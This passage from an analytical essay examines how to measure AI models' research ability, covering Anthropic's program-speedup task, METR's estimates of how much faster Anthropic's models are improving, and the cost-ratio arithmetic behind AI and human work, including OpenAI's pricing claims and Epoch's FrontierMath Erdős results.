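Anthropic tracks its own models with a similar task, which is to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Successive models went from making the program run about 3 times as fast to about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

The latest model's figure of 52 is 13 times the human figure of 4, but this does not make the model 13 times as good as a person, because the human figure describes one working day. Nobody has reported what the same person would achieve in a week. If each doubling took equally long, a person who reached 4 times in four to eight hours would reach 52 times in 11 to 23 hours. But later doublings are usually harder, because the easy improvements come first.

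The NanoGPT contest shows how much harder speed-ups can be when a program contains little waste. A fourfold speed-up equals about 139 successive gains of 1%, which would take 2,200 hours in the contest at METR's average rate. The same speed-up takes four to eight hours on Anthropic's program. Converting a speed-up into human working time therefore requires knowing how much waste the program contained at the start.

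The result shows that Anthropic's models are extremely good at one part of research, making programs run faster. This is useful because researchers spend much of their time trying ideas that fail, and a model can try them quickly. The result is weak evidence about parts of research where success is harder to define. OpenAI found large differences even between routine jobs. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

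METR tested judgement more directly in November by asking models to design new evaluations, which its staff then scored. The staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have made some progress at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR's tests included too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them.

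Anthropic's overall progress has sped up far less than its training code has. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

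Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate is also based on easily scored tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement. It is still better evidence about research than the 52-fold speed-up, because it concerns the models that all the research produced.

### What a cost ratio shows

Money can combine labour, computing and experiments in one figure, which suits someone deciding whether to use an AI system. But the answer depends on the cost of the whole job, including the cost of the system's failures. Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $150 an hour, or $600. An AI system attempts it for $30 and succeeds half the time, and checking the result takes an hour. If the person does the task whenever the system fails, the average cost is

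$30 + $150 + 0.5 × $600 = $480.

The system is 20 times as cheap per attempt, but using it saves only 20%. If its price halves, it becomes 40 times as cheap, yet the average cost of the job falls only to $465. If checking takes two hours instead of one, the average rises to $630, and the company would do better without the system.

A company can also change a cost ratio by changing its prices, even when ability stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and charged 20% less per token than for GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The price cut alone would have reduced the cost only to 80% of its earlier level. The rest of the saving must have come from a change in the model, which would have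 had to use less than about 42% as many tokens if the mix of input and output was similar.

OpenAI also claimed to beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this test at about 5% of the cost. But it ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and its own model at a lower one, and Fable's score covered 113 of the 122 tasks. A lower setting might have changed Fable's cost more than its score.

How much people choose to spend on something also indicates its usefulness. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, twice the cost of a person working eight hours at $150 an hour. The median researcher said they would trade 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. Researchers evidently value the agents highly, but they do not pay for them, and OpenAI's own cost is probably below the list price. These figures therefore do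 not show that the agents' work is worth what it would cost a customer.

Cost ratios are least informative when one side may be unable to do the task. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

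Under the spending limit, Epoch spent at most $20,400 on the first result, or $10,200 per solution. The larger total comes to at least $44,000 per solution. If that total includes the first runs and their two solutions, the other three solutions cost about $67,000 each. All these averages include money spent on problems that Astra did not solve, so adding 68 problems that it could not solve would roughly double the cost per solution without changing Astra's ability.

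At $150 an hour, $44,000 pays for about seven weeks of a mathematician's time, so it is less than the human cost of a problem that takes a mathematician a year but more than that of one that takes a week. If no mathematician has solved a problem, its human cost is unknown, and the years people have already spent on it give only a minimum. Astra's failures also give only a minimum. A problem it could not solve for $300 might cost $1,000, or the model might be unable to solve it at any price.
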